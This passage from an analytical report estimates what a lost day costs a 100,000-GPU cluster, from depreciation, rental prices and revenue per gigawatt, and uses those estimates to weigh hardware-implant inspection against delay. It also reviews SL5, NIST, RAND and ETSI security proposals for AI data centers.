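The site then came online in stages. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026) reports more than 16,000 working GPUs by mid-January. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* estimates 67 MW of computing power at the end of 2025, 131 MW in early March and 262 MW by early July. In November, Intrator had told analysts that nearly all of the delay would be over by the end of March. The whole site took about three months longer, but CoreWeave never said which part of the site his forecast covered, so the public evidence only supports an estimate of "several months" for the delay.

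### Depreciation and the cost of capital

The owner of an idle cluster has paid for machines that lose value, with money that could have earned a return elsewhere. At Bernstein's prices, the 1,389 racks that hold 100,000 GPUs cost $4.72 billion, and the building, power and cooling cost another $3.47 billion. (Scaling Epoch AI's estimate of $9.9 billion for Denton by power gives $7.8 billion, within 5% of the total.) Suppose that the hardware lasts six years and the building 20, and that capital costs 10% a year:

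hardware: $4.72 billion ÷ 2,190 days = $2.16 million a day

building: $3.47 billion ÷ 7,300 days = $0.48 million a day

capital: $8.19 billion × 10% ÷ 365 = $2.24 million a day

The total is about $4.9 million a day. The 10% rate is a guess between two rates that CoreWeave has faced. In 2025 it borrowed at 4 to 4.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate of around 4%, or roughly 8% in all. In November 2026 some of its bonds yielded more than 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). A lost day costs $4.4 million at 8% and $6.2 million at 16%.

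The depreciation part is open to doubt, because it assumes that a GPU loses the same value every day whether or not anyone uses it. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* describes an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that every GPU model it tracked rented for 9% to 143% more in 2026 than a steady six-year decline would predict. Intrator also said that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s two quarters early, at a price within 5% of the original. If a day of computing is worth nearly as much at the end of a contract as at the start, the owner loses little more than the financing cost, about $2.2 million a day, when the customer accepts a later end date.

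This method also leaves out the profit that the owner expected to make.

### GPU-hour prices

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs produces 2.4 million GPU-hours a day, so its daily rental value is 2.4 million times the hourly price per GPU. The prices in the table are from autumn 2026, except for the consultancy IntuitionLabs' ranges, which are less precisely dated. The implied prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the mid-October H100 prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

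| GPU and type of price | Price per GPU-hour | 100,000 GPUs for a day |
|---|---|---|
| H100, transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | $6.6 million |
| H100, median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | $8.5 million |
| H100, implied price, 28 November | $2.95 | $7.1 million |
| H200, implied price, 28 November | $6.88 | $16.5 million |
| B200, implied price, 28 November | $9.52 | $22.8 million |
| B300, implied price, 28 November | $10.85 | $26.0 million |
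| B200, range across providers | $2.12–6.04 | $5.1–14.5 million |
| GB200 NVL72, range across providers | $10.50–27 | $25–65 million |

This section uses the 28 November price of the B200 because the B200 belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the GPUs in a GB200 rack. The price is shaky because EconoTimes does not name the index it comes from. In that index, the H200's price is also more than twice the H100's, while IntuitionLabs gives a normal premium of 25% to 30%, so a few unusual deals may be distorting the index.

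Reports also disagree on how much prices rose. Using the same a16z data, Asianet Newsable gives increases since January of 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, while iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143% and 54%. iXBT may have mistaken the premium over the six-year decline for the increase since January, because its highest and lowest figures match the ends of the premium's 9% to 143% range. Either way, prices rose steeply, so a lost day cost far less at the start of the year.

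Rental value overstates the loss for most owners. Offering 100,000 GPUs at once would push the price down, and some hours would go unsold. An idle cluster also saves electricity, perhaps $0.4 million a day, assuming it would draw 300 MW, including cooling, at $60 per megawatt-hour. Owners rent out most large clusters at prices agreed with the customer long in advance.

A laboratory whose cluster is late may not find replacement GPUs at any listed price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs.

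### Revenue per gigawatt

CoreWeave's large contracts bring in roughly $9–10 billion a year per gigawatt of active power. According to Rallies' *CoreWeave Guides Q1 Revenue at $1.9B–$2.0B, 14% Below Estimates, Plans $30B–$35B Capex*, the company expected to end 2026 with 1.7 GW of active power and revenue of at least $17 billion a year, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Its November 2026 forecast gives about the same figure per gigawatt, with revenue of $13–13.3 billion in a year when power was due to grow from 0.85 to 1.7 GW, or 1.275 GW on average. The figure for the last quarter of 2025 is lower, about $8.7 billion, perhaps because some of the new capacity had only just started to bring in revenue.

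At Abilene's power per GPU, 100,000 GPUs need 206 MW:

$10 billion × 0.206 ÷ 365 = $5.6 million a day

That works out at $2.35 per GPU-hour, a quarter of the B200 price in November. CoreWeave signed many of its contracts before prices rose, and part of its fleet is older.

At this rate, the $150 million that CoreWeave took off its 2025 forecast equals 27 lost days for a 100,000-GPU cluster, or 21 for the whole Denton site. The site was months late, but most of it was not due to earn a full quarter's revenue in 2025 even on the old schedule, and some of the delay fell in 2026.

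The company that owns the building loses much less from a delay than the company that owns the GPUs. Core Scientific (2026) was billing for 437 MW in July 2026, worth about $635 million a year. At that rate, 206 MW brings in $0.8 million a day, about a seventh of what CoreWeave would earn from the same power. A developer therefore has less reason to hurry than its tenant, unless the lease includes penalties.

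Revenue per gigawatt doesn't account for what an idle cluster saves on electricity or for customers who leave. iTiger's article cites sources who said Microsoft had cut back its contracts with CoreWeave because of delays at Denton. CoreWeave found another customer when OpenAI later signed a $12 billion deal for servers there, but an owner in a weaker market might not.

### A model that comes out later

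None of these three methods includes the value that a laboratory puts on training a model sooner, and there seems to be no published estimate of it. As an invented example, if a new model would add $5 billion a year to a laboratory's revenue, releasing it a day late would cost about $14 million in sales, more than twice what CoreWeave would earn from the cluster that day. A laboratory racing a competitor might lose more, because some customers would switch and not come back.

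The loss could also be close to zero. A laboratory with several clusters can move its most urgent training run to a working cluster and postpone less urgent work. A late cluster delays a new model only if no other cluster could train it in time.

The stock market's reaction is a poor guide to the cost of a lost day. The $33 billion in Wang's headline is more than 200 times the cut in CoreWeave's revenue forecast, and investors were also worried about the company's debt and an AI bubble.

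### Holding one rack or the whole cluster

An inspection that holds one rack for a day delays 72 GPUs. The other 1,388 racks can keep working, so the loss is 1/1,389 of the cost of delaying the whole cluster for a day.

| How the day is priced | One rack held for a day | Whole cluster held for a day |
|---|---|---|
| Financing only | $1,600 | $2.2 million |
| Depreciation and cost of capital | $3,500 | $4.9 million |
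| Revenue per gigawatt | $4,100 | $5.6 million |
| B200 price of 28 November | $16,500 | $22.8 million |

One more X-ray machine and photography bench, with secure rooms for both, would cost about $1.7 million at the prices assumed for Abilene. Together they would inspect about 1.45 closed-tray racks a day. At CoreWeave's revenue per gigawatt, a buyer would lose $1.7 million by holding one rack for 419 days, or the whole cluster for seven hours. The equipment is therefore not worth buying to release one rack a day sooner, but it would save about three times its cost if it kept a queue from delaying the whole cluster by a day.

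Most real queues fall between these cases. Suppose the 1,389 racks arrive evenly over 30 days, 46 a day, and the buyer has 28 pairs of stations, which release 41 racks a day. The last rack comes out 4.1 days late, and the average rack about two days late. If each rack can start work as soon as it is released, the delay costs $11.6 million. If nothing can start until the last rack is ready, the delay costs $23 million. Four more pairs of stations would cost $6.8 million and remove the queue, so they are worth buying either way, even if the buyer scraps them afterwards.

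A buyer can limit the cost of most delays by choosing what to inspect first. A late server usually holds up only its own rack, but a missing switch near the center of the network may hold up hundreds of racks. Inspectors should therefore finish inspecting the switches before the racks that depend on them arrive.

A false alarm in one rack could delay the whole cluster. If an inspector finds an unexplained part in one tray, somebody has to decide whether the other racks may run while analysts examine it. Stopping the whole cluster for a day would cost $5.6 million, nearly as much as inspecting every tray. It would be sensible to decide in advance which racks to isolate and who may restart them. A confirmed implant is different, because every rack from the same production run could contain one.

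### Racks that wait anyway

In a 2025 podcast with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella said that power was a bigger problem for him than the supply of chips. TechRadar quotes him as saying that Microsoft has "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Techzine's *Satya Nadella* has a fuller quote, in which he says this may happen to a company that can't finish buildings fast enough close to power. The shorter quote is still fair, since he went on to say that this was his problem today and that he lacked "warm shells", which are empty data centers with power and other infrastructure in place. The published quotes don't include how many chips were waiting or for how long.

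A little later, Intrator described the limit differently, telling analysts that there was plenty of power and would be for the next couple of years, but a shortage of finished buildings connected to it. Both men were short of places to plug in GPUs, but the cause matters to inspectors because it affects where the racks wait. If only the grid connection is late, the racks can stand in a finished hall and inspectors can set up next door, but if the building is late, the racks wait in a warehouse.

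CoreWeave's accounts show a $2.8 billion increase in infrastructure not yet in service. If that increase consisted entirely of GB200 racks, which is surely an overestimate, about 820 racks were waiting. During the delay, ten pairs of stations could have photographed and X-rayed all of them in 57 days without holding up the site. There is no sign that CoreWeave did this.

Late buildings were still common in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that an analytics group using satellite images saw possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites. Construction executives said they were short of electricians and pipe fitters. The companies denied delays, and Oracle said its sites for OpenAI were on time. In November, *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that another Texas site might finish weeks or months later than planned.

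If racks at four in ten sites sat idle long enough to be inspected without delaying the cluster, a three-day inspection would cost an average of $10 million in lost time instead of $17 million. The saving is probably smaller, because a buyer who learns early that a building will be late is likely to postpone deliveries. Leaving $2.8 billion of equipment idle costs about $770,000 a day at a 10% cost of capital. If deliveries were postponed, the racks would arrive just as the building opened, when an inspection would delay the cluster most.

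An owner with several sites may also send waiting racks elsewhere. Intrator told analysts that CoreWeave could move its infrastructure from one customer to another. If another building has spare power, the racks could be running there, so every day of inspection costs money again.

Waiting also gives an attacker more time. A rack stored in a warehouse for two months needs guards and seals throughout, and an inspection in the first week cannot detect tampering in the seventh. Inspectors would do better to inspect racks near the end of the wait, if they have enough stations to finish before the power comes on.

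### How many days of delay a buyer can afford

The simplest break-even is the delay at which lost time costs as much as the inspection itself:

break-even days = cost of the inspection program ÷ cost of one lost day

A 100,000-GPU cluster has a quarter of Abilene's racks, so the table uses a quarter of Abilene's program costs. It counts only the days of delay to the whole cluster's start.

| Depth of inspection | Program cost | Days, financing only | Days, revenue per gigawatt | Days, November B200 price |
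|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | $4.0 million | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Photographs and closed-tray X-rays | $6.8 million | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Full teardown | $40 million | 18 | 7.1 | 1.8 |

The Abilene estimate assumed that each rack spends three days in inspection. If all three days extended the schedule, the delay would cost $17 million at CoreWeave's revenue per gigawatt, two and a half times the cost of the photographs and X-rays. A buyer who can overlap even two of those days with burn-in or slack in the building's schedule saves more than the entire program costs.

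A more generous limit, one percent of the hardware price, is $47 million for this cluster. Photographs and X-rays would leave $40 million of that, enough to cover a delay of about seven days if a lost day is valued at revenue per gigawatt, or less than two days at the November rental price. A full teardown would leave enough for only 1.3 days at the first value, or about seven hours at the second.

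Whether any delay is worthwhile depends on the harm that inspection prevents:

affordable days = (chance of an implant × chance of finding it × harm − program cost) ÷ cost of one lost day

There are rough estimates of the program cost, but nobody has measured the other terms in the brackets. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the cluster contains an implant, an inspection would find it half the time, and an undetected implant would cause $10 billion of harm. The inspection then prevents an expected loss of $50 million, which justifies a delay of up to nearly eight days. If the chance is 0.1%, the inspection prevents an expected loss of only $5 million and costs more than it saves, even if the cluster starts on time.

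## The SL5 standard and other proposals for highly secure AI data centers

The draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), the strictest of the current standards and designs for highly secure AI data centers, calls for inspecting critical hardware before its first use, by methods such as X-ray. None of these standards and designs specifies the share of servers an owner should inspect, the hours per server or the cost. At a facility of about 1,000 GPUs, photographing and X-raying every closed tray would cost about $1.8 million, or 3.7% of the hardware price, if the owner bought the equipment for that one job. If ten facilities shared the equipment, each would pay about $120,000.

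### What the documents require

The US research organization RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model (RAND 2024). The fifth, SL5, is for owners who expect top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND said at the time that some of the measures needed against such states were not yet feasible.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have since drafted controls for that level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They assume an attacker with about 1,000 skilled people, several years, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. Version 0.1 covers only the steps with long lead times. It adds guidance to SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal contractors already have to apply that catalog, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For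 AI Data Center Security*.

Under SR-10, the catalog's control for physical inspection, the owner decides which systems to inspect for tampering, and whether to do so at random, at a fixed interval or after a warning sign. NIST's examples of warning signs include changed packaging, a new factory location and an employee's return from a high-risk country. Its explanation of SR-10 concerns equipment that has left the organization's control, which fits a laptop taken on a trip better than a new server.

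Thiergart and colleagues extend NIST's SR-10 to new hardware. They recommend that owners inspect critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-ray, material analysis and electrical testing. But they leave SR-10's blanks for the owner to fill in.

Another control, SR-5(2), has owners test a sample of AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) before accepting a delivery. The tests check that an accelerator can keep the host computer out of its memory, prove its identity and reject unsigned firmware. Thiergart and colleagues don't give a sample size. A tray could pass all three tests even if it had an implant elsewhere on the board.

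NIST released a draft for AI data centers, SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states may install backdoors in servers, accelerators and network equipment. They call the hardware supply chain poorly secured but leave it to a companion project. Their remedies include a hardware root of trust (a protected component that checks software before it runs) and "zero trust", under which every user and device has to prove its identity continually. The draft is voluntary for private companies, though Mondaq expects parts of it to appear in procurement contracts.

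RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for SL5 facilities that only run trained models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, joins some of them with links that carry data in one direction only, and restricts physical access. The European standards body ETSI published security requirements for AI computing platforms in June. According to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026), platforms must support secure boot, which helps ensure that nobody has altered system components.

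| Document | Physical inspection for tampering | Share of units | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-10 in NIST SP 800-53 | Yes | Owner decides | Owner decides |
| SL5 Standard, version 0.1 | Yes, before first use and periodically | "Critical" hardware, which the owner defines | X-ray, material analysis and electrical tests, as examples |
| NIST SP 800-239 (draft) | No | None given | None given |
| RAND's inference design (published summary) | Not mentioned | None given | None given |
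| ETSI TS 104 033 (as reported) | Not mentioned | None given | None given |

None of the five provides an estimate of inspection time or cost. At Abilene, an owner could comply with SR-10 by photographing a random 5% of the trays for $1.8 million or by taking every tray apart for $160 million.

The SL5 guidance is stricter, but it has a similar gap. An X-ray of a closed tray counts as a radiographic examination, yet it would probably miss a single tiny chip under a GPU. An attacker with $1 billion could build such an implant. The guidance would be more useful if it set a testable target, such as finding nine in ten dummy implants 1 mm wide.

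FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI: A Gap Analysis* lists hardware, firmware and the supply chain among the weak points of existing standards. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that the US defense research agency DARPA hire a program manager for physical supply chain security.

### Inspecting a facility of 1,000 GPUs

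A small high-security facility might hold 14 NVL72 racks. This number is an assumption, chosen to resemble a pilot facility for running models. The racks would contain 1,008 GPUs in 252 compute trays, plus 126 switch trays, and would cost about $48 million at Bernstein's price per rack.

One photography bench and one X-ray cabinet, each working 16 hours a day, could inspect all the closed trays in about ten days. The work would take 434 labor-hours and about eight people. A full teardown with four benches and one factory X-ray machine would take about 25 days, 1,512 labor-hours and eleven people. The same teardown at Abilene would take 600,000 labor-hours.

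The next table uses the Abilene prices for labor, machines, rooms and damage, with two guards on duty around the clock during the inspection. In the first column, the owner buys the equipment and scraps it afterwards. In the second, ten facilities split one year's cost of the equipment. The percentages are shares of the hardware price.

| Depth | 14 racks, own equipment | 14 racks, shared equipment | Abilene, 5,560 racks |
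|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | $0.46 million (1.0%) | $0.07 million (0.15%) | $16 million (0.09%) |
| Photographs and closed-tray X-rays | $1.8 million (3.7%) | $0.12 million (0.24%) | $27 million (0.14%) |
| Full teardown | $2.8 million (6.0%) | $0.48 million (1.0%) | $160 million (0.85%) |

Inspection costs more per rack at the small facility because its equipment stands idle after a few weeks. With its own X-ray cabinet, the facility pays $127,000 per rack, compared with $4,900 at Abilene. Labor and damage per rack are the same at both. A shared inspection line, perhaps at an assembler or a government site, therefore makes more sense than a private one. If all 14 racks waited ten days, the owner would also lose about $560,000 in revenue, assuming it earned as much per unit of power as CoreWeave, though revenue is a poor measure of what an emergency government facility is worth.

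A full teardown of 14 racks is realistic, and the assumed attacker is a good reason to do one. At a damage rate of 1%, technicians would break only two or three compute trays.

The small facility has one weakness that a campus lacks. Its 14 racks weigh 19 tonnes, about one truckload, so an attacker who intercepted that truck could put the same implant in every compute tray. Comparing the trays with one another would then not reveal the implant, so inspectors would need to compare them with design files or with images of another buyer's trays.

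Periodic inspection adds a smaller burden. If every rack went through the three-day closed-tray inspection once a year, the facility would lose 0.8% of its computing time and spend about $43,000 a year on labor.

### Buying early and storing under guard

An owner who buys the hardware well before the building is ready can inspect it without delaying anything. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study of model weight security, suggests that the US government build strategic reserves of critical AI components, modeled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, so that it could add secure capacity quickly.

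If servers are bought early, inspecting them takes as many hours of work but no longer delays the cluster build, so a smaller team can do it with fewer inspection machines. Storage by itself does not detect tampering, and an implant present at purchase will still be there months later.

Keeping racks idle is also expensive. At a 10% cost of capital, financing 14 idle racks for a month costs about $390,000, or 0.8% of their price. As a share of hardware price, that is nearly six times the cost of closed-tray inspection at Abilene. After six months, the financing would cost more than the small facility's X-ray program, and the GPUs would be six months closer to obsolete. A few weeks of storage is enough for 14 racks. A government reserve would have to replace its stock regularly and inspect the new stock each time.

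### Inspecting at the assembler and sealing the unit

The owner can instead inspect the trays at the assembler's plant, seal them and check only the seals on arrival. If the plant X-rays the boards before it fits the cooling plates, X-raying the 252 compute trays takes 84 machine-hours, or a little over five days on one machine. Checking the seals on all 378 trays, at five minutes each, takes about 32 labor-hours, compared with 434 for a new round of photographs and X-rays.

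A seal replaces the second inspection only if nobody can copy it, which NSA tried to prevent in 1984, or get around it. An attacker with SL5 resources might still open a tray through a panel that the seal doesn't cover. The seal also can't reveal tampering that happened before someone applied it, so a bribed technician could seal a tampered tray and make it look safe.

Recording who handled each unit makes such an attack harder. Nevo wants the government to track components from factory to data center and to map where tampering could happen along shipping routes. Aarne's *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes linking electronic proof of each component's identity to tamper-evident cameras and access logs, which outsiders could check. These records could reveal that someone had opened a tray at an unusual hour, but tampering by a technician with a legitimate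 reason to open it would look like routine work.

Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators that detect tampering themselves and perhaps erase sensitive data in response. This works somewhat like a seal inside the chip's package, where sensitive data is unencrypted during computation, but it does not cover the rest of the board. Depending on the design, an inspector who removes a cooling plate or uses a strong X-ray beam might also trigger the tamper response. Before loading any secrets, owners should therefore ask the chip maker how to inspect an accelerator safely.

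### Simplifying the hardware

Fewer parts mean fewer places to hide an implant and fewer harmless differences to investigate. RAND's inference design keeps features to a minimum and builds them for one purpose. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) similarly cut every unnecessary step and feature from a data center facing a state attacker. They chose custom equipment with fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and minimal staff on site. They think adding controls to general-purpose equipment has limited potential.

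Simplifying a board mostly reduces the time people spend judging differences. If an analyst without a reference needs five minutes per part, as assumed earlier, a board with 1,500 parts takes 125 labor-hours and one with 500 takes 42. The reduction is much smaller with a good reference, because software then clears most parts. X-ray time hardly changes because it depends on the board's area and metal. Restricting deliveries also helps, because every spare part that enters the building later needs its own inspection.

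A simple design does not detect tampering by itself, and custom hardware creates new problems. Fewer units exist, so inspectors have fewer images to learn from and no identical trays in other buyers' data centers to compare. The small design team and its files also become obvious targets. The SL5 standard recommends custom development for the most critical parts where the supply chain risk is unacceptable, but a laboratory can't do that for a whole GPU. Thiergart and colleagues note that security features have to go into a chip's design before manufacturing begins, so buyers have to negotiate with chip makers years ahead.

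The SL5 standard also limits what an undiscovered implant can do. It requires a network with no outside connections and a physical limit on outgoing data that makes it impractical to copy the weights out. Racks that hold the most sensitive models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The signal from a hidden one-milliwatt transmitter would be only a tenth of a picowatt outside the rack.

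Two proposals for verifying international AI agreements rely partly on this kind of protection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* has guards and inspectors make sure that devices are correctly installed and wired, but does not require them to examine the silicon in depth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises the possibility that several layers of ordinary security would be enough even with untrustworthy AI chips. It also warns that rival states might need years of work before both trusted the same hardware.

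Isolation protects better against theft than against sabotage, because an implant that corrupts calculations or shuts down a server needs no outside connection. An attacker could set it to act on a certain date or after a certain number of operations. Owners who fear sabotage therefore have less reason to skip physical inspection.

### Checking component certificates

NIST's practice guide SP 1800-34 (Boyens, Diamond and colleagues, 2022) shows how organizations can check electronically that the parts inside a new laptop or server are genuine. The manufacturer stores information about the parts inside the machine, typically as a signed list of serial numbers. On delivery, the buyer's software verifies the signature and compares the list with what the parts report.

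Checking a server's components against the vendor's stored list takes minutes per server, needs no tools and can run on hundreds of servers at once, so it fits easily into burn-in. It can replace most label reading, and it should detect a processor, memory module or drive swapped after the server left the factory. Buyers need the vendor's cooperation because the check can't be done without the list.

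An implant need not report its presence, and capacitors, connectors and most other parts on a board cannot identify themselves. Perhaps a few dozen of 1,500 components can, but that number is a guess. If an attacker plants a tampered part before the factory writes the certificate, the certificate will list that part as genuine. An attacker who stole the manufacturer's signing key could also forge a certificate.

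Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs support the same kind of cryptographic proof as its Vera Rubin racks. According to *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, each GPU signs a report on its state with a secret key fused into the chip at the factory, and a remote service normally checks the report once, at startup. An SL5 network has no outside connections, so its owner would have to run this check inside the facility.

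This proves more than a serial number does, because copying the key out of the chip is hard. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial accelerators' threat models exclude physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking also depend on the CPU, so the GPU cannot guarantee them alone. Lyakhov and Michael bypassed the startup check on Nvidia's BlueField-3, which is another reason to look inside even when the electronic result is clean.

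Certificates would let the owner of 14 racks spend less time on labels and more on the boards. They would barely reduce the 434 labor-hours for closed trays, because most of that time goes to handling trays and judging images.

### The race between laboratories

A laboratory that accepts these burdens alone may fall behind its competitors. Nevo, who argues for SL5, makes this point about heavy investment in security and adds that a company bears only part of the harm if its systems fail. One of the five tests for government measures in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, is that a policy should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories.

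Inspection is probably a small part of that disadvantage, because a laboratory inspects most of its hardware once, while other limits in the SL5 standard would affect its work every day. Staff cannot run untested code on the systems that hold the weights, and each such system has to stay in one building. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make training across several sites infeasible.

Nevo and the SL5 team reply that a laboratory can prepare early and decide later. Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. The SL5 team wants laboratories to be able to switch to full protection within six months of deciding to, and aims to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of the standard concentrates on buildings, chip features and supplier contracts because these take years.

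Six months would be enough to inspect even a large campus. Photographing and X-raying every closed tray at Abilene in 180 days would take 22 X-ray machines, 22 photography benches and about 170 people. The machines and rooms would cost roughly $37 million, or 0.2% of the hardware price. If each rack were out of use for three days, the campus would lose 1.7% of its computing over the six months. A full teardown in the same time would need about 240 stations and 580 people, which would be much harder to arrange.

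Before the six months began, the laboratory would have to order the X-ray machines, write inspection rights into purchase contracts, collect the factory's reference images of each board and train X-ray readers on dummy implants. It could do all of this while the GPUs kept running, but it would need new reference images and new training for each new generation of trays.

Early preparation also can't undo earlier exposure. If a laboratory first inspects its servers after running them for two years, an implant may already have copied the weights of every model on them. The reply to the race objection is therefore strongest for hardware not yet put to sensitive use, and it applies well to a small, separate facility for running models. Nevo recommends building such pilots before any full-scale SL5 site, which he expects to cost tens of billions of dollars. RAND likewise recommends its inference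 design for pilots, national security and emergency response, and considers the technology ready.
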